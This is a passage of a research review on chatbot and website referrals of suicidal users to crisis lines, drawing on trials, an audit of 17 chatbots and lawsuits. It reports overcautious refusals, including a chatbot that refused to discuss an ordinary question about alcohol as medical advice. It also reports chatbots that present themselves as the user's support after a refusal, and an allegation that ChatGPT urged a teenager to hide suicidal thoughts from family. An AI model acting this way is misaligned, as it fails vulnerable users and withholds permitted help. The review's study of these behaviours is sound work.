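In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (2024), Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues tried a similar message on the website of 113, the Dutch national suicide prevention helpline. About 3,800 people a month complete the site's anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% of that group go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

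The trial was open to people aged 16 or over who scored in the severe range, unless they said they were very likely to contact the helpline anyway. The researchers randomised 1,222 people, and 772 reached the end. Everyone had to choose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. One group then read a message matched to that reason, with quotes from a person who had sought help and from two counsellors. The control group read the site's usual general advice. At the end, both groups had to choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

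Of the people who read the barrier message, 33.1% clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice. The difference may be due to chance. The barrier message's true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 4, so a large immediate benefit is unlikely. Results for men were similar. Slightly more people dropped out of the barrier-message group (241 of 610, compared with 209 of 612), perhaps because they had more to read.

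The barrier message did increase how likely people said they were to contact the helpline later. On a five-point scale, both groups started at about 2.4. The barrier-message group ended at 2.78 and the control group at 2.55. Because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers could not find out whether any participants called.

### Why a third clicked when a tenth normally do

The control group's 35.7% is more than three times the usual rate, although these people had read only the usual advice. This may be because everyone in the trial did two things that ordinary visitors don't. They had to say what was holding them back, which may have made them reconsider it. They also had to choose between leaving and contacting the helpline, whereas an ordinary visitor can close the page without deciding anything. A chatbot could copy both steps with little effort.

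But the trial cannot show that these steps caused the increase, because no group received the ordinary self-test without them. Participants also differed from the test's usual users because they had agreed to take part in research, and the 35.7% covers only those who finished. If everyone who dropped out is counted as not clicking, about 22% of the 1,222 participants followed the link. That is still more than twice the usual rate, even though the trial had excluded the people who were most willing to call.

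The Dutch and Koko trials made different comparisons, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. On Koko, only one group was asked to think about whether and why they would avoid a crisis service. In the Dutch trial, both groups were asked, and only the text they read afterwards differed. Both results make sense if being asked matters more than the text that follows.

These results also make sense if barrier messages work slowly, because Koko asked people hours later, while the Dutch researchers counted immediate clicks. The rise in stated willingness to call later fits this explanation. But intentions are weak evidence, since 31% of Koko users who had said they were "very likely" to use a service reported later that they hadn't.

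### ResourceBot: 221 prompts and no reported contact

Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, adapted the Koko message for people whose suicidal thoughts they were tracking by phone. They recruited 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. ResourceBot opened, at most once a day, when someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. It asked whether they were in distress, offered services to call or text, and replied to their reasons for not using them.

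Thirty-six people received the tool a total of 221 times, and they opened and answered it 87% of the time. A follow-up survey an hour after each answer asked whether they had used a crisis service. No one reported using one in the 165 completed surveys. People usually answered the message, so a failure to notice it does not explain this result.

In a separate survey each evening, participants reported any crisis resource they had used that day, whether or not ResourceBot had opened. Three people each reported one use over the two weeks. One had called a crisis line, one had gone to group therapy, and one could not remember what they had used. They rated how much it helped as 0, 4 and 5 out of 5.

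This result is weaker evidence against ResourceBot than it may seem. The tool opened for anyone who rated their intent at 2 or higher out of 10, and many of them may have reasonably decided that they didn't need a crisis line. However, people with higher ratings gave similar answers to those with lower ones, so the low threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only 35 people answered the tool at least once. Even if 8% of people like these would contact a service, about one in twenty studies of this size would find nobody who did. Most of the 35 saw the same messages repeatedly and may have stopped paying attention. The study also had no control group, so it cannot show whether ResourceBot made any difference.

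Coppersmith and colleagues, who included Jaroszewski and Nock from the Koko trial, had expected a better result. Besides that trial, they cite *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), a randomised test of a brief automated intervention on social media. Self-reported use of crisis resources increased in both trials, and Morris was an author of both.

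### Reasons for not calling

The three studies that asked people why they would not use a crisis service gave them different lists of reasons to choose from. The table shows the share who chose each reason. A dash means the reason was not on that study's list.

| Reason | Koko app | Dutch helpline | ResourceBot follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53% | – | – |
| I don't want the police called | 43% | – | – |
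| My thoughts are too intense, or I'm scared to talk about my feelings | 31% | 19% | – |
| I don't trust professionals | 20% | – | – |
| My problems aren't serious enough | – | 27% | – |
| It wouldn't help | – | 21% | 46% |
| I can handle it, or would rather solve it, myself | – | 12% | 42% |
| It takes too much time or effort | – | – | 20% |

The Koko column covers people who had said they were unlikely to use a service. Koko and ResourceBot let people choose several reasons, while the Dutch site allowed only one, so its percentages are lower.

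The most common reason people give for not contacting a crisis line depends heavily on which reasons the researchers list. Before the trial, the Koko team asked users to explain in their own words why they avoided crisis services. One of the most common reasons was that they weren't really in danger and could handle it themselves. The team left this reason off its list because a bot cannot know whether the person is wrong, and saying so might seem dismissive. But on the Dutch site and in ResourceBot, reasons of this kind were at or near the top. Fear of the police, which can be answered with a fact, was much less common in ResourceBot. Of the 82 answers given in the tool itself, 5 mentioned the police and 37 said the service wouldn't help.

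Some people's belief that crisis lines don't help came from experience. Of the 74 people in the ResourceBot study, 25 had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. The 16 who had texted one rated it 1.2 on average. To persuade these people, a message saying that crisis lines help would have to outweigh their own experience.

"I just want to chat" is a particularly hard reason for a chatbot company to address, because the user is already chatting. A text line may be the closest human alternative. People using ResourceBot chose texting 81 times and calling 19 times when asked what kind of service they would prefer. A banner that leads with a phone number therefore shows many of them the option they like less first.

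The chatbot may also seem easier to reach. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 47 of the 53 participants said chatbots were always or often available, and 32 said they were always or often likely to turn to one. Crisis lines ranked fairly low for both availability and likelihood of use. Only people who had used a chatbot could take part, which was bound to favour chatbots. But the 988 crisis line is open day and night, so its low ranking for availability suggests that some participants didn't know this or didn't regard the line as available to them.

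Chatbots could ask users what is holding them back, although they rarely do.

### What people click in search results

Google search data is much larger in scale and shows more closely what people do immediately after seeing a message. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) placed an advertisement for the American crisis line above the results of searches related to suicide. Over 16 days in 2019, Google displayed it 16,505 times. It drew 664 clicks, which led to 101 calls, or about 40 clicks and 6 calls per thousand displays. Each call cost $13.57 on average. Google's advertising system counted the calls, so the total doesn't show how many callers spoke to a counsellor.

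The second campaign ran in Australia in 2022 and led to a website with personal stories and calming activities as well as crisis lines. Of 6,227 clicks, 1,419 (23%) resulted in what the researchers called engagement. This included pressing the link to call, but also downloading a file or spending more than two minutes on the site, for example reading a story. The 23% is therefore not directly comparable with the first campaign's 15%.

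| What the person searched for | Times displayed | Clicked the advertisement | Clickers who engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for suicidal thoughts | 9,079 | 6.3% | 30% |
| Distress or a related problem, such as debt | 108,219 | 5.1% | 22% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 3,369 | 3.5% | 31% |

People who searched for suicidal thoughts or intent were the least likely to click. *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* reports the same pattern in a more recent campaign for American veterans, where 18.5% of ad displays led to a click overall but searches about suicidal ideation had the weakest response. This matters for chatbots because a crisis banner mostly appears after the user has written something similar.

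The Australian figures don't prove that people at greater risk are less willing to accept help. Google often shows its own crisis banner for explicit searches, though the researchers could not see when it appeared, and some people may have used the banner instead of the advertisement. Among people who clicked the advertisement, those who had made an explicit search were also more likely to engage than those who had searched for a related problem, though the first group had only 118 people.

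Onie and colleagues randomised only whether people saw a general version of the Australian website or one tailored to their age, though they describe the work as a randomised trial. About 25% of people engaged with the general site and 21% with the tailored ones, so tailoring brought no immediate gain, as on the Dutch site. Nobody was randomly assigned to see no advertisement. The researchers instead compared their click rates with advertising industry averages, so we can't tell from the study how many of the 101 callers would have called anyway. They also mention reports that Google's banner increased calls to the American crisis line by 10% in some cases.

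### Evidence from chatbot users

In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which would benefit from more referrals, but they criticize relying on referrals. They cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one. Some platforms now let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat, but it is not known whether this leads more people to do so.

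The closest study of actual users is *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, October 2026). It followed two groups of American adults who had agreed to try Sona, a chatbot designed to support mental wellbeing. Anyone who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in a questionnaire saw a pop-up that listed crisis services, including 988, and said a member of the team would be in touch. A clinician then phoned, on average about 11 minutes after the alert.

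Even when clinicians contacted people directly, most did not respond. In the first group, 81 of 624 people triggered an alert, and clinicians reached 25 of them (31%). They emailed crisis resources to the other 56, and two replied. In the second group, what people wrote to the chatbot could also trigger an alert. Clinicians texted as well as called this group, and reached 73 of the 172 people who triggered alerts (42%). The texts probably helped, since they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts across both groups. But the second group also had more severe symptoms and could trigger several alerts in a month, so the improvement may have other causes.

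The study doesn't report whether anyone contacted 988, but it does show that some people who avoided the clinicians kept using the chatbot. In the first group, 48 of the 56 people whom nobody reached had at least one more conversation with Sona, 444 in total. A chatbot may therefore get more chances to recommend help than a website does.

Some of those who didn't answer may not have needed urgent help. Clinicians in the second phase completed 71 standard suicide-risk assessments and found no sign of risk in 30. Only one person reported having suicidal thoughts at the time. Many of those reached also already had other support. In the first group, 18 of the 25 were receiving mental health treatment.

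### Does contacting a crisis line help?

How much a crisis message can help depends on the service it leads to. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018. Callers generally became less distressed during the call, and in some studies less suicidal. In one study of 100 recorded calls to an Australian line for children, suicidal thoughts decreased significantly, though 14% of the callers were still suicidal at the end.

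However, the evidence was weak. The reviewers judged 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. About half measured only effects during or immediately after the contact, and many of the rest lost touch with a large share of callers. Most studies had no comparison group, so some callers may have felt better because a bad moment had passed. The strongest trial covered 1,507 calls to the American crisis line and found that callers were less suicidal by the end when the counsellor had received special training. This shows that the quality of the conversation matters, but the trial did not test how callers would have fared without one.

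The quality of crisis line calls varied a great deal. A study of 1,431 calls to an American network found that in half of them counsellors did not ask about suicidal thoughts, and about one call in six fell below a minimum standard. Many callers in another study also did not act promptly on the crisis line's own referrals, with 42% having followed up a referral to further care about two weeks after the call.

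None of the studies in that review covered text lines. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap. It reviews 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, including seven of text-based services. In a survey completed by 13,130 users of the American crisis line's chat service, two-thirds of the suicidal users found the chat helpful, and 45% said they felt less suicidal by the end of it. In a smaller Canadian study, 78% of people who texted a crisis line said they were less upset afterwards.

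Spahn and colleagues overstate the evidence for phone and text services when they call it robust. Most of the studies they reviewed lacked a comparison group, and they didn't formally assess the studies' quality. Both reviews include a study of 526 chats at the Dutch helpline. Spahn and colleagues report positive effects overall, while Hoffberg and colleagues report mixed results, in which 20% of the users seemed to feel better and 33% did not.

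People who use crisis lines disagree just as much about whether they help. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025) cites interviews with 155 users of a crisis line for American veterans. Nearly 82% called it helpful, and of those who had been suicidal, nearly 83% said the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves. By contrast, the ResourceBot participants' average rating was about 1 out of 5. Neither group is typical. The veterans had been referred to a suicide prevention team and had agreed to an interview. The ResourceBot study admitted only people with suicidal thoughts in the past week, which left out anyone a crisis line had helped recover.

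Comparing callers with people who don't call has a similar flaw, since people at greater risk are more likely to call. In Hong Kong, older people who had used a telephone helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of older people in general, but the helpline probably didn't cause the difference.

Researchers cannot ethically forbid suicidal people from calling. They could randomly assign a barrier message and then check whether the group that received it had fewer suicidal thoughts a week later. The difficulty is that such a message changes what only a few people do. Suppose that contact lowers distress by 10 points on a 100-point scale (an invented figure), and that the message brings in 4.4 more people in every hundred, the more cautious estimate from Koko. Average distress in the whole group would then fall by only

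10 × 0.044 = 0.44 points

If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial would need about 51,000 people in each group to detect that. A helpline's website couldn't easily recruit that many, but a large chatbot company could.

### What a click leaves out

Click-through can overstate how much good a crisis message does. At least 563 of the 664 clicks in the American Google campaign led to no call. ResourceBot participants also had a permanent list of crisis services on their phones, and on 199 occasions they chose a service from it to read about. They reported one call to a crisis line in their evening surveys. Counting calls can also overstate the benefit, because a call may end before anyone answers.

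Click counts can also miss real benefits. Someone may save the number in a banner in case they feel worse later, or the message may persuade them to tell a friend or call their therapist. Counting clicks would have missed the group therapy session in the ResourceBot study, as well as any later calls by the Dutch participants who pressed "exit" but had become more willing to contact the helpline.

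These errors matter less when a company compares two versions of a banner, because some of them affect both versions equally. But a larger button or a forced choice could attract more clicks from people who want to get past the screen, with no increase in calls. A company that judged its banners by clicks alone would then keep the wrong version.

Zuromski and colleagues suggest finding out whether the people referred make contact by asking users afterwards and working with crisis organisations. A crisis line could, for example, give each chatbot its own keyword for users to text, then count how many conversations began with that keyword and how many lasted more than a few minutes. The banner should say that the keyword identifies the chatbot but not the person.

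## What happens when the user declines help?

People in crisis often turn down help, so companies whose chatbots recommend a crisis line should expect many users to decline. Most safety tests end before the user refuses. An October 2026 audit continued after the refusal and found that some chatbots repeat the recommendation through ten refusals, while others drop it after one.

### Why people refuse

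Psychologists use "help negation" to mean refusing or avoiding available help, and also the tendency of people with more severe symptoms to be less willing to seek it. *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation* (Wilson and Deane, 2010) studied 302 Australian university students. Those with stronger suicidal ideation were less willing to seek help from family, friends or professionals, and more inclined not to seek help from anyone.

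These students were young, mostly female, and reporting only what they intended to do. In contrast, *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults* reviews studies of older groups in which people with mental health problems or a history of suicidal thoughts were more likely to seek help. Both findings could be right. People with severe problems have more reason to seek help at some point in their lives, but they may still be unwilling when they feel worst, which is when a chatbot is most likely to recommend it.

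Part of a user's reluctance to accept help may come from the suicidal thoughts or depression itself. *Cognitive, affective and social processes involved in help-negation after critical suicidal thoughts* compared 279 people who had suicidal thoughts with 279 who did not, none of whom were seeking help. The results suggest that some processes behind help negation are specific to suicidal thoughts and others are shared with depression. If so, a chatbot that responds well to a user's stated reason for declining help will not always change their mind.

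Some people also refuse help because they don't want to burden others. Young adults interviewed for *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back for this reason, even from people they knew cared about them.

### People who tell a chatbot and nobody else

The same worry leads many people to chatbots. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). Only 30.7% said they couldn't afford professional help, and 71.3% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

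One in five was afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant's husband had Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if the participant was admitted to hospital. Showing a crisis line number, even repeatedly, would not solve that problem.

About 33 participants (16.3%) used AI as their only support. Of these, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey cannot show whether AI had replaced other support or whether these participants had no other support available. It also included only people who had used AI for support, so it doesn't show how many suicidal people confide only in AI.

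Other studies suggest that most people with suicidal thoughts still prefer to tell a person. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for such thoughts. They were less willing to use a chatbot than to turn to friends, family or professionals. Willingness to use a chatbot was largely unrelated to willingness to seek help from people. After the researchers adjusted for each person's general willingness to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to approach friends but more inclined to approach a partner. These links are tentative because the sample was small.

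People who look for help online may also be talking to someone in person. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, a British survey of patients, found that 91 of 585 had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts. Those who had used the internet in connection with suicide were more likely to have told someone (87.8%, compared with 72.8% of the others). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that young Americans who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to ask chatbots for advice. Many of these users already have a professional to talk to, but the professional may not know how bad things are.

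Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Their favourite was acknowledging what the person had said and then showing standard crisis resources. They were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers used these rankings to calculate how strongly people preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over more conversation, with zero meaning no preference. The average was 1.30 among participants without recent suicidal thoughts, 0.54 among those with them, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk, such as suicidal thoughts and a recent hospital stay. The people at highest risk were therefore nearly indifferent. They did not reject referrals outright, so a chatbot might be able to persuade them to accept one.

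### An audit with ten refusals

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Clinicians on the team wrote 15 opening messages based on a standard suicide-risk scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act. The team sent each message to each chatbot ten times, which gave 150 conversations per chatbot and 2,550 in all.

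When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user politely declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. After the first reply without a referral, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history.

The main measure was persistence, the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help. A language model from a company outside the test checked each reply for a referral, defined broadly enough to include a passing mention of a crisis line or advice to be near other people.

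All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 2,542 of them (99.7%) it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific service. The chatbots differed much more after the user declined. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, the most in the audit, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01, the fewest. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at the first refusal in at least 148 of its 150 conversations, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after the tenth refusal in 149.

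Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped offering help after the first refusal at least half the time. More expensive models did no better as a group than cheaper ones. ChatGPT's default model, which serves its free users, never continued offering help through all ten refusals.

The chatbots were somewhat more persistent when the user stated an intention to act. They repeated their advice through an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead, 3.30 after active thoughts of suicide, and 4.27 after a stated intention. After adjustment for differences between chatbots, the average was 1.26 refusals higher for a stated intention than for a passive wish. The gap between the most and least persistent chatbots was much larger, at almost ten refusals, so how much repeated advice a user received would depend far more on which chatbot they used than on whether they stated an intention to act.

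Severity mattered more after the change of subject. Across all the chatbots, the referral came back in 40.0% of conversations that began with a passive wish to be dead and in 68.4% of those that began with an intention to act, or about 1.7 times as often. Nepal and colleagues report an odds ratio of 10.07, which compares the odds in conversations with the same chatbot and doesn't mean that referrals came back ten times as often.

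### Are newer versions worse?

The audit included five pairs of older and newer chatbot versions, and in every pair the newer one persisted less in recommending help. GPT-5.6 Luna still recommended help after ten refusals in 66.0% of conversations, compared with 20.7% for its successor, GPT-6 Luna. The rate was 54.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.0% for GPT-6 Sol.

The declines in all five pairs of models don't establish a trend across the industry, because the large ones were all at OpenAI. Both pairs of Claude models started close to zero, so they had almost no room to fall. Gemini Flash dropped from 9.94 to 9.33, partly because the newer version sometimes returned an empty reply, which ended the count. Without the conversations that ended this way, the two versions scored 10.00 and 9.75.

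The audit cannot show why persistence fell. Developers may have trained newer models to repeat themselves less, which many users would welcome in ordinary conversation. Whatever the cause, a company that checked only the first reply would have seen no change between versions.

### Is a persistent chatbot a caring one?

A chatbot can score highly on persistence by repeating the same advice and ignoring everything else the user says. The table shows what eight of the chatbots did besides referring the user to help. The columns on safety questions give the share of replies, and the other two the share of conversations.

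| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety while the user was refusing | Referred again after the subject changed | Asked about safety after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
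| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 50.3% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |

When users declined help, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it but hardly ever asked whether they were safe. The four Claude models asked about safety in 90.7% to 100% of their replies to refusals but rarely mentioned outside help. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for the United States and Britain. When the user declined, it said it was staying and asked about their safety, but left out the referral. A crisis counsellor would probably want a reply to include both the question and the referral, and GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to this.

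DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 showed similar persistence, since both soon dropped the referral. After the user changed the subject, however, Claude returned to the referral in 76.0% of conversations and DeepSeek in 1.3%. Pausing and raising the referral again later may be a reasonable way to treat someone who has just declined help, but the persistence measure cannot distinguish this from giving up.

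The audit does not show whether Claude would have recommended help again two messages later if the user had kept talking about suicide, because the count stopped at the first reply without a referral and the script then moved straight to medieval history. The figures for replies to refusals are also based on very different numbers of replies, about 150 from Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,492 from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

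Another weakness is that the user was scripted and declined help in the same words every time, whereas real people hesitate, explain themselves and sometimes change their minds. The user also ignored nearly all the chatbot's questions. Asking whether someone is safe is useful mainly because the chatbot can respond to the answer, and here it almost never got one.

Like several earlier tests, the audit tested models on their own, without crisis banners. An app might keep a crisis line on the screen after the model has stopped mentioning it. But Claude's banner doesn't reappear for two hours after it is shown, so a user who dismissed it and then declined the model's referral might see neither the banner nor another referral during that time.

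### Asking why

Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user. Nearly half of the 8,818 came from the three most persistent chatbots, so the figure mostly reflects persistent chatbots, but the less persistent ones did not ask much more often. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, asked most often, in 12.2% of its replies to refusals.

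The largest gap between the chatbots and the "question, persuade, refer" routine is that the chatbots don't ask why a user declines help. In that routine, persuading someone involves finding out what stands in the way and helping them deal with it. Trials of messages about such barriers have had mixed results outside chatbots, so asking why may not lead more people to call. But without asking, a chatbot cannot tell a user who fears the police from one who has already called and found it useless.

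The chatbots that stopped referring users to human help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Across the 17 chatbots, the correlation between how long a chatbot kept referring users and how often it did this was −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. The correlation was still −0.74 when the researchers compared only the replies to the first refusal. This is worrying because a user who has just turned down human help may hear that the chatbot is enough.

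The finding depends on a difficult judgment, though. A reply counted only if it positioned the chatbot as the support the user had, and offering to keep talking wasn't enough. A language model judged the replies, and it agreed with a human rater 84% of the time on this question, the lowest rate for any question the researchers analysed. When three other models judged a sample of 200 replies, they found the behaviour in 14.5% to 28.0% of them, compared with 35.0% for the study's own judge. One of the three also ranked the chatbots rather differently. The link is probably real, but its strength is less certain than the correlation suggests.

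Nobody has tested how many times a chatbot should recommend help. Instead of repeating the recommendation, it could suggest a smaller step. Varadarajan and colleagues propose that a chatbot could help the user think of someone safe to talk to, draft a short message to that person or rehearse what to say. They add that it shouldn't assume the relationship is safe or promise how the other person will react.

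Their survey gives some support for starting with friends. Participants whose chatbots had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). The survey found no detectable link between suggestions of professional or crisis support and contacting a professional, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. The results rely on participants' memories of the past year. Participants with supportive friends may also have mentioned them to the chatbot, making it more likely to suggest contacting them.

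### Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg

Adam Raine's death in 2025 shows how little we can learn from counting referrals. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT drew the 16-year-old away from his family and urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from them. They also allege that OpenAI had replaced a rule to refuse such conversations with an instruction never to leave them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers say ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", Claims Journal (2025) reported.

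According to Fortune (2025), the parents say that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. OpenAI's figure of at least 100 referrals could be consistent with this account. If ChatGPT made 100 referrals, each in reply to a different flagged message, about 27% of the flagged messages would have received one. This is a rough check, because OpenAI's figure is a minimum and the two sides may have counted different things.

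OpenAI states in its filing that ChatGPT referred Raine to help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him. That many referrals would score well in a test of persistence, but if he did say this, advice to contact a trusted person would have repeated a step that, by his account, had already failed. It would have been more useful to ask whom he had told and who else might listen.

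Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how serious her condition was. ChatGPT recommended that she contact 988, but it is unclear whether she did. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, ChatGPT also advised her to make a safety plan, get professional help and confide in people close to her (Speaking of Suicide, 2025).

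Rottenberg already had a therapist, so general advice to find professional help did not address her problem. She needed to tell the therapist what she was telling ChatGPT, and a chatbot could have offered to help her prepare for that conversation. Reiley, her mother, believes ChatGPT kept Rottenberg from opening up to others. One case cannot show whether Rottenberg would have told someone without the chatbot.

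### Alerting someone else

If a user keeps declining help, the company can contact someone else. ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if the teenager shows signs of acute distress, and it can alert the trusted contact an adult user has nominated, as described earlier. Raine's and Rottenberg's conversations took place before either feature existed.

An alert could reach users a referral cannot, because it doesn't depend on the user accepting help at that moment. It suits teenagers in particular, since most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody. But a parent may be part of the reason a teenager is in distress, and alerting that parent could make things at home worse.

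The loss of privacy could also harm people who never trigger an alert. Many people already keep suicidal thoughts to themselves because they fear the police or a forced hospital stay, and Speaking of Suicide predicts that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it notified the police, crisis line staff or anyone else. No study has measured this, but the fear of telling professionals reported in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey makes it plausible.

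Whether alerts would still bring more people into contact with human help depends on how many users stop confiding. Suppose that referrals alone lead a share r of at-risk users to human help, that alerts bring in a further share a, and that a share s stop confiding because of the alerts and so get neither. Alerts come out ahead if

(1 − s) × (r + a) > r, or equivalently s < a / (r + a)

If referrals reached 10% of users and alerts a further 20% (both figures are invented), adding alerts would reach more users overall unless more than two-thirds stopped confiding. This calculation favours alerts because it leaves out the value of the conversation itself. In the survey, 107 people rated staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges as very or extremely important, and 65 of them said AI helped with this often or almost every time. Users who stopped confiding could lose that help as well as the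 referral.

The trusted-contact feature is optional, which limits the loss of privacy. Users who fear an alert can leave it off and keep talking, and those who have set it up can remove the contact at any time. But because it is optional, it also reaches fewer people. In the survey, 40.1% of participants said one reason they used AI was that they had nobody they trusted, and these people may have no one to nominate. Many others would have to nominate the person they were trying not to worry. Users who are willing to set it up are probably more open to human help than those who refuse every referral.

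Before staff review a case, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves. This is fairer than a secret alert, and it may prompt some people to reach out first. It also lets a user who doesn't want the contact to know stop writing.

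## Can a warning distress the user, and how should it be worded?

An ordinary crisis message, like an alert to a relative, might make someone stop confiding in a chatbot. A few small studies describe people who felt ashamed, rejected or watched when a chatbot stopped discussing their problem and gave a scripted safety message. None of these studies measured whether the message left anyone at greater risk, so that harm is plausible but unproven.

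A user might talk to a chatbot for an hour and get warm, detailed replies, then mention that they sometimes wish they were dead and receive two formal sentences and a phone number. The number may be useful, but the user may also conclude that they said something wrong or that somebody is monitoring them. If they then don't mention the feeling the next time they have it, the detection system has less evidence of risk, so a message meant to lead them to help could make a later referral less likely.

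### The "abrupt refusal" hypothesis

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot's safety rules cut off an emotional conversation without any transition. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safeguard, not from the original problem.

Ni and Yang draw on psychotherapy for their argument. By the profession's ethical standards, a therapist who suddenly ends treatment without preparing the patient has abandoned them, which can revive old fears of rejection. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist, since it shares no agreed goals with the user and has no professional accountability, but they argue that people who confide in a chatbot may feel its withdrawal in a similar way.

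The article is a viewpoint and reports no outcome data. Its main example is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by someone who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. Ni and Yang say that researchers still need to separate the harm caused by how a chatbot refuses from the distress the user already had. That will be difficult, because most users who are correctly shown a safety warning are already distressed. Ni founded a company that works on AI and mental health.

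Some conversations do end suddenly, as with the model in DistressBench that sometimes returned no text. But in most of the tests described earlier, the chatbots kept replying, so a change of tone is probably a more common problem than silence.

### How refusals feel to users

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Their broad definition of a refusal included steering the user towards another subject. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal while looking for support.

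Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49). The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so ordinary refusals might score higher. These averages give little reason to think refusals usually do harm, but opinions varied widely.

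In the interviews, users described how bad refusals affected them. One felt ashamed, as though the chatbot had blamed her for raising something inappropriate. Another became angry and felt he was losing a friend. A third was chatting about how alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot told him that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He no longer felt it was on his side and began to wonder what might happen to the things he had told it. His account comes closest to the feared loss of trust, although Tang and colleagues do not report whether he confided less afterwards.

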